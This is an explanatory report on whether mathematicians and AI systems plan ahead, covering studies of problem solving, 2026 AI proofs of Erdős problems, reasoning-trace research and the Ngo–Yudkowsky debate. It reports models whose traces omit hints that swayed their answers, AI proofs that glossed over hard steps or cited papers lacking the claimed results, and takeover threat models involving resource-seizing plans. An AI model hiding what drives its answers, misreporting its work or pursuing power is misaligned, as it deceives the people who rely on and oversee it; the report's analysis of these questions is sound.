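The best evidence that mathematicians look ahead comes from Carlson and Bloom's *The cyclic nature of problem solving* (2005). They watched 12 mathematicians work on four tasks and listened to them describe what they were doing. The mathematicians repeatedly cycled through four phases, which Carlson and Bloom call orientation, planning, executing and checking. Carlson and Bloom also noticed a smaller cycle, in which a mathematician thought of an approach, imagined how it would go, and then accepted or rejected it.

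For example, someone might do this on a problem like the following. A square sheet of paper has an area of 3 and is white on the front and black on the back. You fold one corner toward the opposite corner until the visible surface is half black and half white. How far is the corner from the crease?

A mathematician might first think of trying several folds and measuring the areas. She imagines doing this, sees that it would bring her closer to the answer without giving it exactly, and drops the idea. Next she thinks of calling the area of the flap f. The flap shows f of black. Folding it removes f of white and covers another f, which leaves 3 − 2f of white visible. She sees that this will give her one equation with one unknown, and only then starts writing. Setting the black and white areas equal gives f = 3 − 2f, so f = 1. The flap is a right-angled triangle whose height h, measured from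 the crease, is half the length of the crease, so its area is h². The corner is therefore 1 from the crease.

This is lookahead, and it is unusually visible. In Schoenfeld's recordings, people often give up a path after following it, but here the mathematician rejects an approach without trying it, so she can only be responding to what she expects it to lead to. Someone acting from habit would have no reason to pause between having the idea and using it.

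It also goes beyond what Gowers and Ganesalingam's program does, perhaps partly because the program chooses single moves, while the mathematicians Carlson and Bloom studied judged whole approaches.

But the cycle isn't quite consequentialist planning, because the mathematician doesn't seem to compare several outcomes. She considers one approach and asks whether it will work. Simon called this satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced fire commanders usually make decisions this way. They imagine carrying out the first plan that occurs to them and think of another only if they see it going wrong.

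A mathematician loses little by satisficing on a set task, because any correct solution will do. She could lose more in research, where one proof might settle only the case in hand and another might lead to a new theory, so she would have to compare them to know which to pursue. We can't tell from the recordings whether mathematicians make such comparisons, since the tasks gave them no reason to.

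Carlson and Bloom attribute the mathematicians' good decisions to a large store of well-connected knowledge and to their ability to manage their emotions. The knowledge matters because nobody can imagine how an approach will go without knowing how similar ones have gone. Schoenfeld's students rarely looked ahead. They weren't in the habit of asking where a calculation was going, and they may also have known too little to answer.

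Twelve people is a small group, and the follow-up I know best is even smaller. In *Similarities and Differences Between Proving and Problem Solving*, Savic compared the same framework with the work of a topologist and a graduate student, who wrote proofs with pens that recorded their writing, and found many similarities and some differences.

### Seventy-four minutes of mathematics

Some mathematicians have left a written record of their thinking without a researcher asking for it. Besides the Polymath projects, such as the one on Erdős's discrepancy problem, Tao ran a series of smaller ones in which anyone could help solve a problem from the latest International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Participants posted their ideas as comments on a blog, and the guidelines allowed tentative or even wrong ones.

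In the third of these, 27 people solved the problem in 74 minutes with 174 comments. The problem concerns a finite set of points in the plane, no three of them on the same line. A line passes through one point and turns clockwise around it until it meets another. It then turns around that point until it meets another, and so on forever. The task was to show that we can choose the starting point and line so that the line turns around every point infinitely often.

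*Seventy four minutes of mathematics* (Pease and Martin, 2012) analyses the discussion. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) repeats the results and sorts the comments by main activity.

| Activity | Share of comments | A comment of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 33% | If the points form a convex polygon, the problem is easy |
| Conjectures | 20% | Perhaps any starting point and line will do |
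| Proof | 14% | Remove the outermost points, then use induction |
| Concepts | 10% | For each point, define the order in which a turning line meets the others |
| Other | 23% | Clarifications, references to other comments, jokes and smiley faces |

Only about one comment in seven was mainly about how to prove the result, but the examples participants discussed were also directed at it. One participant could find only one case in which the line never reaches some of the points, where it keeps going round the outside of the set, and asked whether anybody knew another. The participant was trying to find out what a good starting line must avoid.

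The example contains a useful clue. A line that goes round the outside has all the other points on one side, so we might look at how many points lie on each side. That number turns out not to change. When the line moves from one point to the next, the old point joins the side that the new point has just left. Suppose there are 2k + 1 points, and start with a line that has k on each side. It will always have k on each side. Now take any other point. Some line through it also has k points on each side, because if we turn a line through the point by half a turn, the two sides swap, and the count changes by one at a time. Two different parallel lines can't both have k points on each side, so when our moving line reaches that direction, it must be the same line. The moving line therefore passes through every point during each half turn. (An even number of points needs only a small change.)

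Mathematicians also use examples to invent conjectures, understand them, test whether they are plausible, disprove them and modify them, according to Pease and Martin in *Automating “human-like” example-use in mathematics*. The olympiad problem calls its process a windmill, and several participants in the discussion pictured the turning line as ending at its pivot, like a windmill's sail. They found an apparent counterexample, an equilateral triangle with a point in the middle, which exposed the misreading.

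We shouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages. Martin and Pease write in their introduction that 24% of the comments developed the final proof, but their breakdown gives 14%. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) divides the comments into smaller pieces and includes those posted after Tao announced that the group had found a proof. It reports a nearly equal split among the five categories, with examples at 20.3%. In both analyses, people spent most of their effort on things that would never appear in the finished proof.

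### Before the "aha"

Carlson and Bloom's cycle doesn't explain ideas that arrive suddenly, the kind mathematicians like to tell stories about. Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, looked for them in videos of mathematicians working alone at blackboards in their own departments. They analysed six people with doctorate-level training, three men and three women, who each tried to prove two statements, one about sets and one in geometry. Both came from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates, in which the typical score in most years is 0 or 1 out of 120.

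One researcher, who didn't know what the team expected to find, noted each time a mathematician's attention shifted from one thing on the board to another, such as from an equation to a diagram. Another noted each time a mathematician said something like "aha" or "oh, I see". The twelve sessions lasted just over four hours and contained 24 such moments. Including a pilot by another mathematician, the team recorded 4,653 shifts of attention and 27 of these moments.

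The team then measured how surprising each shift was:

h = −log₂ P(E | C)

Here E is the shift, C is what the mathematician did in the previous minute, and P(E | C) is the probability of the shift, estimated from that minute. If she went from the diagram to a certain equation half the time in that minute, doing so again scores 1. A shift with a probability of one in four scores 2, and a completely predictable one scores 0.

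The average score was 1.23 shortly before an insight, 1.25 shortly after one and 1.07 the rest of the time. The scores started to rise more than two minutes before the mathematician spoke. One woman had drawn a line to represent an interval of numbers, and she usually looked from it to a list of numbers next to it. About thirty seconds before an insight, she instead went from the line to a triangle on the other side of the board, a shift with a probability of 0.11.

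The difference is real but small. A score of 1.07 corresponds to a probability of about 48%, and 1.23 to about 43%. When the team shuffled the order of the shifts 500 times, a rise this large before insights appeared only about 3% of the time. But an average rise before known insights isn't enough to predict an insight, because we would also need to know how often behaviour becomes less predictable without an insight following. The mathematicians presumably also had insights that they didn't announce.

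Still, this is evidence against taking Poincaré literally when he says nothing in his earlier thoughts had prepared the way. An idea may surprise a mathematician even though she has been connecting its parts with her eyes and hands for two minutes. But these ideas came during work, so they are little evidence about ideas that come away from it, as Poincaré's did when he boarded the omnibus.

Whether the rise involves planning depends on why it happens, which Tabatabaeian and colleagues leave open. A mathematician who has got nowhere may deliberately stop using her first idea and look for new connections because of what she might learn. Or frustration may loosen her attachment to the first idea. Or she may connect two things by accident because both are on the blackboard. The videos would look much the same in all three cases, and asking her afterwards would bring back the problem that Nisbett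 and Wilson described.

### Following a whole project

Someone else set all these tasks, and the people doing them knew that solutions existed. To see how mathematicians steer their research, we would need a recording of a project that might fail. The full Polymath projects come closest. Gowers, who started them in 2009, thought the first project might be the earliest full record of how anyone solved a serious research problem, including the false starts and dead ends. Nielsen, in an update on the polymath project, recommended it to research students as a way to see mathematicians trying out ideas, making mistakes and backtracking.

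*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) reports that the projects on olympiad problems always solved them within 48 hours, while several of the research projects started well and then stalled when the initial ideas ran into obstacles nobody could overcome.

Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, compared comments from the research and olympiad projects. They expected that discussion of an open problem might quickly drift from its starting point, so they measured how many words each comment shared with the project's opening post. The research comments were closer to the opening post than the olympiad comments were. A smaller group of people also did most of the work in the research projects. This is some evidence that a research project can keep to its target over weeks or months, but the target was public, and anyone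 who got interested in something else probably stopped posting. Sharing words with the opening post is also a crude sign of pursuing its aim.

They also tested whether breakthroughs are recognisable when they happen. Participants had marked certain comments as highlights, and a program trained to pick these out did better than chance and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. The text of the comment itself helped more than what people wrote before and after it. This matters for planning because a mathematician who can't tell a promising position from a useless one has no intermediate positions to aim for. The task was hard for both the program and the students, which suggests that breakthroughs are difficult to recognise, at least for outsiders.

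Polymath may not be typical research. Its rules asked people to post small steps quickly and discouraged them from going away to think for long, as Wiles did. Tao thought it was broadly similar to ordinary research, but *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) treats this as an open question. Kloumann and colleagues express a similar reservation.

In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year following four molecular biology laboratories and recorded their meetings. Few studies like this exist for mathematics, which is harder to observe than other sciences, partly because so much of it happens in one person's head or on a board that someone wipes clean. Martin and Pease mention Michael Barany, who traced how mathematicians' ideas move from informal thoughts to seminars and papers, but that kind of study doesn't show how a mathematician chose between ideas at a particular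 moment.

### What an hour leaves out

The sessions that Tabatabaeian and colleagues analysed total about four hours, far less time than a research project can take. Huh does about three hours of focused work a day, and he and his collaborators spent two years looking for a nicer proof of one theorem. At 250 working days a year, that would be 1,500 hours for Huh alone.

The missing hours also involve different decisions. A researcher has to ask whether a statement is true, whether anyone will care, and whether she should be working on something else, questions that someone with an hour for a competition problem doesn't face. She can also change the question. Tao replaced Elliott's conjecture with a weaker one that he could prove, but participants in these studies would have failed the task if they had done something like that.

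Even the good habits in these recordings may not carry over to research that takes years. Schoenfeld's mathematician did well because he abandoned paths that didn't seem to be leading anywhere, which is sensible on a twenty-minute problem. If Wiles had done the same, he would have given up on Fermat's Last Theorem in his first year.

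## How AI systems reach proofs of open problems

Recordings of mathematicians mostly cover an hour or so of work on a problem that somebody has already solved. A language model's reasoning trace can be longer, since a program can save all of it even if the model works for days on an unsolved problem. In 2026 such models began to solve well-known open problems, so we can ask whether they did so by looking ahead.

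### What the systems could do by late 2026

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems Paul Erdős posed, 652 of which were open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of five AI models on 68 open conjectures. Bloom picked only conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and the research organisation Epoch AI gave them to the models. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget, 72 hours and no internet access. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. Two other OpenAI models and two from Anthropic settled none.

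Further attempts with Astra, many on larger budgets, brought the total to five and cost over $220,000. The test probably understates what the models can do, since a model may find an argument but exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example of how long the translation can be. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof is 18 pages long, and the Lean version is 1.2 million lines.

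On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of Bloom's 68 problems were solved at once, and by 29 October Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved.

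About 42% of the manuscripts' main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the collection raw research data and warns that some of the other results may be wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than a day after releasing them.

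Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three larger claims that OpenAI made on 26 October, including a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use, rests on sound mathematics. OpenAI has kept that proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, says researchers have verified the proof, but the report is second-hand and the result is only days old.

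Nearly all of these reports originate with the companies that sell the models. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had instead found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The later results are much better supported, but we still rarely learn about the failures. In August OpenAI announced ten results, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls a selection. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that generating the text needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Epoch's total for five was over a hundred times as high, mostly because it included failed attempts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at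 MIT, told Scientific American that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model couldn't solve.

### Searching a tree and writing a text

Some programs find proofs by searching a tree of possible steps. One of them, AlphaProof, helped Google DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It starts from a statement in Lean and repeats the following steps.

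1. A neural network suggests several next steps and gives each a probability.
2. Lean carries out a step and returns what would then remain to be proved, or an error.
3. The network estimates how much work the new position still needs.
4. The program uses this estimate to update its view of the earlier positions, and chooses where in the tree to look next.

The search ends when nothing is left to prove. Programs of this type often use a formula descended from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero to choose what to look at next:

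score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is how well step a has turned out so far, P(a) is the probability the network initially gave it, n(a) is how often the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the program has tried one step 15 times, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6, and another step once, with Q = 0.3 and P = 0.4. The first scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.65 and the second 0.3 + 0.4 × 4/2 = 1.1. The program therefore tries the second step next, although it has done worse so far, because one try is weak evidence. The formula crudely accounts for the value of information.

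AlphaProof plans, in the full sense defined at the start of this report, toward a goal that lies entirely within mathematics. It uses Lean to find out what each possible step leads to, and it compares the results before choosing one.

A language model such as GPT-6 Astra works differently. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a model of this kind, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek started with a model that had learned to predict the next piece of text, gave it problems with known answers, and let it write out many attempts. It then rewarded the attempts that ended correctly, which made similar writing more likely. The model learned to try special cases and give up on approaches in its reasoning trace, without anyone writing rules for when to do so, because these steps tended to come before correct answers.

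The training rewards results, but we can't infer from this how the trained model chooses its steps. Natural selection also rewards results, and it produced spiders, which don't forecast anything. The model might have learned to work out where an approach leads before taking it, or only which phrases tend to come next in a successful solution.

Companies also run these models in groups and give them tools. In Epoch's test the model could run programs, keep a to-do list and hand parts of the work to copies of itself. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that in an earlier test on other conjectures, neither this set-up nor a library of papers did better than a much simpler set-up. So a separate place to write plans may not add much to what a model already does in its trace. Running many agents at once may matter more for the hardest problems. In September OpenAI announced a solution of a famous problem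 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it at once for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work for one agent. Nearly all of the October results, by contrast, came from one agent given one prompt, though some took several attempts.

### What the traces contain

Ming Li and colleagues (2025) coded traces much as Schoenfeld coded his recordings. They took thousands of sentences that DeepSeek-R1 had written while solving mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and labelled each with one of seven activities, such as planning, exploring, carrying out a step or checking. They later applied similar labels to other models and found that those trained to reason at length moved back and forth between exploring, working and checking, while ordinary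 models mostly worked straight through to an answer.

Labeling something a plan doesn't show whether it had any effect. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a solver might work backward by noticing that 32 is 8 × 4, then making 8 from the other three numbers as 30 − 25 + 3. The team trained two small models by rewarding correct answers. One, from Alibaba's Qwen family, reached about 60% accuracy, while Meta's Llama stayed near 30%.

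Before training, Qwen was already more likely than Llama to check its work, drop failing approaches, set subgoals and work backward. When the team showed Llama examples of these habits before training it, Llama caught up with Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. So setting subgoals and working backward seem to help a model solve problems, and a model can learn them as ways of writing, much as Pólya hoped students would learn his questions.

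Yue Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1 and an early Qwen reasoning model on hard mathematics and science questions, and found that the models switched approaches far more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. Over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line of thought that other language models judged to be correct and capable of leading to the answer. Accuracy rose somewhat when the team made the models less likely to use words that signal a switch, such as "alternatively". Schoenfeld's students usually failed in the opposite way, by sticking to their first direction. A model that drops a good idea after a few lines seems unable to predict reliably where the idea will lead, though it may simply have learned that changing direction often helps.

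These were 2025 models working on problems with known answers. A trace is also only partly a record of the computation behind an answer. Researchers at Anthropic showed this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Norman Maier's participants mentioned the hint from the swinging cord about as rarely.

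A model can also plan without writing the plan down. Another Anthropic team looked inside a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the team could detect a representation of the word "rabbit", and when they suppressed it, the line ended in "habit" instead. The model had chosen a rhyme and then written a line that led to it. This was planning over a single line of verse, so it tells us little about long proofs, but it does mean that a model may have planned even if its trace contains no plans.

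Epoch has published full transcripts of some of its successful attempts, including the code the model ran. For its October release, OpenAI published only abridged summaries of the model's reasoning, for ten of the 372 families. It did not publish the prompts (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Mathematicians have mostly had to rely on the finished proofs to judge how the models think.

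### Five solutions to Erdős's problems

Epoch ran some problems several times, which allows a comparison that we can almost never make for people.

| Problem | Question | Attempts that solved it | Distinct arguments | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How tightly can we pack whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums? | 2 of 4 | 1 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if its finite parts are all nearly two-colourable? | 6 of 6 | 3 | $47 to $271 |
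| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers? | 4 of 4 | 3 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many lines force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | 1 of 3 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates occur when a network must avoid a given pattern? | 1 of 3 | 1 | $617 |

Bloom's count of distinct arguments, which comes from a quick reading, suggests that Astra doesn't follow a fixed route from a problem to its proof. Chance also affects whether a run succeeds. If each attempt has a one in three chance of success, a single attempt will usually fail, but at least one of three attempts will succeed about 70% of the time. This would partly explain how a company that makes many attempts can announce a stream of solutions while a test that allows one attempt gives a score of 3%.

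The solution to problem 548 is short enough to outline. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network with no loops. For example, under the conjecture, any network with twelve points and thirteen lines contains every tree with four points. Twelve lines are not enough, because four separate triangles have twelve points and twelve lines but contain no tree with four points.

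Astra's proof lists the network's n points in every possible order and, for each order, counts the points joined to the first one. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! of the orders, and each time it adds its number of lines to the total. Every line has two ends, so if there are m lines, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. The proof then shows, by building the tree up piece by piece, that the total is at most (k − 2)n! for a network without the tree. Dividing both by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n, so a network with more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain the tree.

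Bloom calls this proof surprisingly short and elegant. It resembles the averaging in Erdős's proof about coloured lines, so its method wasn't foreign to the subject, yet nobody had found it in over sixty years. If Gowers is right about how language models succeed, mathematicians may have missed it because they pruned the approach that leads to it. Or too few people may have looked hard in this direction. We can't tell from the proof which explanation is right.

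The disproof of problem 1 gives a different impression. Erdős asked whether a set of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums must contain a number at least as large as some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The subsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 all have different sums, as do those of 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Astra showed that with enough numbers the largest can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as we like. Its argument used a sequence of matrices, and Bloom found it easier to understand after rewriting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He thinks the proof of problem 571, the hardest of the five, will take mathematicians some time to understand properly.

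### When somebody else has found the lemma

The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, says that in his own work discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians started First Proof, a test in which somebody has already found the statements to be proved. Most of its first ten questions were lemmas from the founders' own unfinished papers. *First Proof* (2026) says that the test covers only the final and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the framework are already in place.

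In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter test. They collected ten new problems with unpublished solutions of at most eight pages, ran four AI systems themselves, and had thirty experts referee the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one answer that was correct or needed only small repairs. Three systems solved a problem by Richard Schwartz, all by adapting his published proof of a similar problem. On another problem, one system's approach differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. No system made real progress on a problem in metric geometry.

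The referees repeatedly found that the answers handled routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by calling them standard or by citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A solver who works backward from a target can easily leave a gap like this when she reduces the theorem to a statement she can't prove. A person would normally know the gap was there, but we can't tell whether the models did.

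In the third batch, released on 14 October, a wrong answer could lose marks, while admitting to a partial result lost none. A system called ProofCouncil got nine of ten problems right and GPT-6 Astra seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Another system, Siege, got three right and declined to answer five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the batches into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

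First Proof tests whether a system can prove a lemma it is given. In Epoch's test, Astra received only the conjecture, so it had to find its own intermediate steps, such as the count of orderings in problem 548. Finding those steps is at least part of what Litt finds hard. The other part is choosing what to study, since he describes his research as looking for the most basic situation that mathematicians don't yet understand, and nobody gives him a conjecture to start from.

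### What mathematicians say has changed

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, a panel recorded for Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* discussed what AI leaves out. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist, questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. He compared his work to storytelling, in which he explores a landscape and wonders how to make it interesting for his colleagues. He also said he knows what is right long before he fills in the details. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University was more impressed by AI's proofs. He pointed out that a system with a 1% success rate on a thousand problems would produce ten good papers a year, which would be a fine career for a person. Such a system would need very little judgement about which problems to attempt.

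Kontorovich also said that a week after the unit-distance result, people used its ideas to settle the sum-product problem, although the version for whole numbers was still on Bloom's list in August. So a machine's proof can add to what people understand, if they study it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), his lecture at the same congress, Terence Tao separates generating a proof from verifying it and digesting it. Digesting is now the slowest step. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that one of OpenAI's October proofs had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anybody understood it. Even verification can be incomplete. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

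Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, argues in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* that solving open problems was never the only way to contribute to mathematics, or necessarily the most important. He says mathematicians prize it partly because it is the easiest way to show they have done something new and interesting, and companies choose it for much the same reason, to answer sceptics. He warns that anyone who hopes AI can't pose problems, write good explanations or build theories will be disappointed.

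Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI to work on safety, imagined an intermediate stage in a post quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). He describes an oracle that can settle any statement but can't make definitions, and says a mathematician who had one would immediately ask it a thousand questions. She would still choose each question for what its answer might teach her, so more of her work would be forecasting what is worth knowing and less would be finding proofs.

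Neither Epoch's test nor First Proof measures how well AI systems make such choices. Adamczewski and Bloom say their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to test whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

It isn't clear who chose the questions in OpenAI's October release. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of them were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed the questions itself. If so, it did some of the work that Litt considers harder than proving things. OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked about this.

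## Whether capable AI must plan over outcomes

AI systems can now prove theorems that experts couldn't, and one may have chosen some of its own questions. It is less clear whether a system that capable must also plan over outcomes in the world. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2021, before any AI could do research mathematics. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

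### Ngo and Yudkowsky on theorem provers

Yudkowsky and Ngo talked in a written chat on 5 September 2021, moderated by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky expected that whoever first built a very powerful AI would have between three months and two years before others caught up, and would have to use it to do something drastic enough to stop them. Ngo hoped that AI could help with safety research instead. He started with theorem proving because he thought it was a clearer example of work that an AI might do brilliantly without being dangerous.

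Ngo expected that an AI trained only to prove theorems, perhaps by having one system set problems for another, could go far beyond human ability without having any goals about the world. He thought people were a misleading guide here, because our ancestors had to survive all day in a hard environment and evolution did not select them for mathematics. He also pointed to GPT-3, a language model that could already do some reasoning while hardly pursuing goals. Mathematics seemed to him much closer to pattern recognition than running a company is, because a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods.

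Wiles does not fit that contrast neatly. He needed much more motivation and memory than a mathematician whose problem takes an afternoon, because he stayed with one problem for years and revived a method he had dropped three years earlier.

Yudkowsky replied that "Human math is very much about goals", since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He thought people do algebra with the same mental equipment their ancestors used to chip handaxes and outwit each other, so a machine with good enough equipment for algebra could probably do those things too. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which will then be able to drive blue ones whether you want it to or not. He also mentioned John von Neumann, a mathematician with wide interests who had opinions about politics and helped develop the theory of how an agent should rank outcomes.

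Yet Yudkowsky conceded that if aliens offered to rescue humanity in exchange for a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, it might work to build a shallow mind that had memorised an enormous number of proof patterns. He thought it plausibly much easier to build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not agentic. He said he would make such a prover his first line of research if a list of theorems could save the world without the AI having to explain them to people.

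His objection was that no list of theorems would save the world, and that other work is more dangerous because it requires planning. A scientist, for example, has to form hypotheses about the real world and choose experiments for what they will teach her. He thought that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably be harmless if it were as intelligent as a dull person, but he was less sure about one as intelligent as Einstein. Ngo expected a wide gap between the level of intelligence needed for great science and the level at which a system would decide to take over.

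### Where the direction of the search comes from

Yudkowsky added that a mathematician built like GPT-3 would need an "outer framework", similar to AlphaZero's, to direct its search. GPT-3 only continued text and had no separate program to select what to examine next.

AlphaProof has a framework of this kind, but a year after its silver-medal result, OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without one. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says three people did it in two months with general-purpose reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, rather than formal verification tools. In January 2026 a software engineer, Neel Somani, pasted a problem into ChatGPT, let it think for 15 minutes and got a full solution, according to Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level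 Math Problems*. Most of OpenAI's October results came from one agent with one prompt. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI runs some search behind the scenes, but its researchers don't describe one.

So results at this level, at least, didn't need a separate framework. But unlike GPT-3, the models that succeeded were also rewarded for correct answers during training. Yudkowsky was right that predicting text alone wouldn't supply enough direction, though the direction now comes from further training of the same network rather than from a program around it.

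He had also doubted that larger language models would reach general intelligence, partly because nobody could make GPT-3 search more deeply, as they could with a game-playing program. People can now run a model on a problem for 15 minutes or 72 hours, or run 10,000 copies at once.

This matters because Yudkowsky's hopeful case relied on keeping the search separate. An engineer can read AlphaProof's search program and see that it compares only positions in Lean. In a general language model, whatever directs the search is mixed up with everything else the network has learned. The companies want general systems. Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad work, told Scientific American that they wanted methods that work beyond mathematics. Most solutions to open problems now come from systems unlike Ngo's, which is trained only on theorems.

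### Plans that work

Another argument, from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, doesn't depend on how the AI is built. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by his colleague Raemon, gives a partly fictionalised account of the conversation in which he made it. Wentworth considers a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He thinks most of the plans near the top involve gathering resources and using something that predicts outcomes and steers toward the ones it wants, because that is a simple and effective way to get difficult things done. He thinks most of them also treat people badly, because a plan that respects what people value has to contain a description of those values, which is long, while "get more resources" is short.

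Suppose that respecting human values adds ten binary digits to the description of a plan. If we picked working plans at random, and each extra digit had a one in two chance of being right, only about one in a thousand would respect those values. With a hundred extra digits, fewer than one in 10³⁰ would. By this estimate, someone who asks an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, for a hundred plans would probably get none that respect human values, even if she expected half to be reasonable. She might not be able to tell that they were all bad. Wentworth argues that the list of plans is already dangerous before any AI has chosen or done anything.

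The conclusion depends on how the AI draws plans from the list. A language model doesn't pick them at random, since it has learned from text people wrote, and most people's plans for curing cancer don't involve seizing hospitals. Wentworth could answer that the familiar plans haven't worked.

Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. The argument clearly fails for beating a grandmaster at chess, because chess programs do it without pursuing any other goal. He thought it very likely fails for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and guessed that it fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. But the argument has the same form for every task, so something else must explain why it would hold for curing cancer and not for chess. People need a lot of agency to cure diseases, but they are badly designed for abstract thinking,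 so a less agentic system might beat them at medicine as it does at chess.

One reader answered that a task's difficulty and its isolation from the real world both matter. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company are both hard, but only the proof is isolated. Another reader pointed out that a person who had to win at chess by any means would get a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and that a general AI might be just as resourceful. Ngo said this missed his question. He agreed that a highly agentic AI would do undesirable things when given almost any task, but he wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would have to be.

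We can make his reply more precise by distinguishing a proof from a plan for getting a theorem proved. Every proof of the Riemann hypothesis would consist entirely of mathematics, but many of the plans that end with somebody having a proof would involve hiring mathematicians, buying computers or getting rivals out of the way. Wentworth's argument applies to plans for getting a proof, which an AI that searches only for proofs never considers.

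If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November holds up, AI has helped to prove it before any AI has taken over the world, as Ngo hoped. This supports his view only moderately. Alpöge used Claude, which is a general system and not one specialized in proving theorems. And we can infer little about an AI's goals from the fact that it hasn't seized power if it would have failed anyway.

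### Long tasks and wanting things

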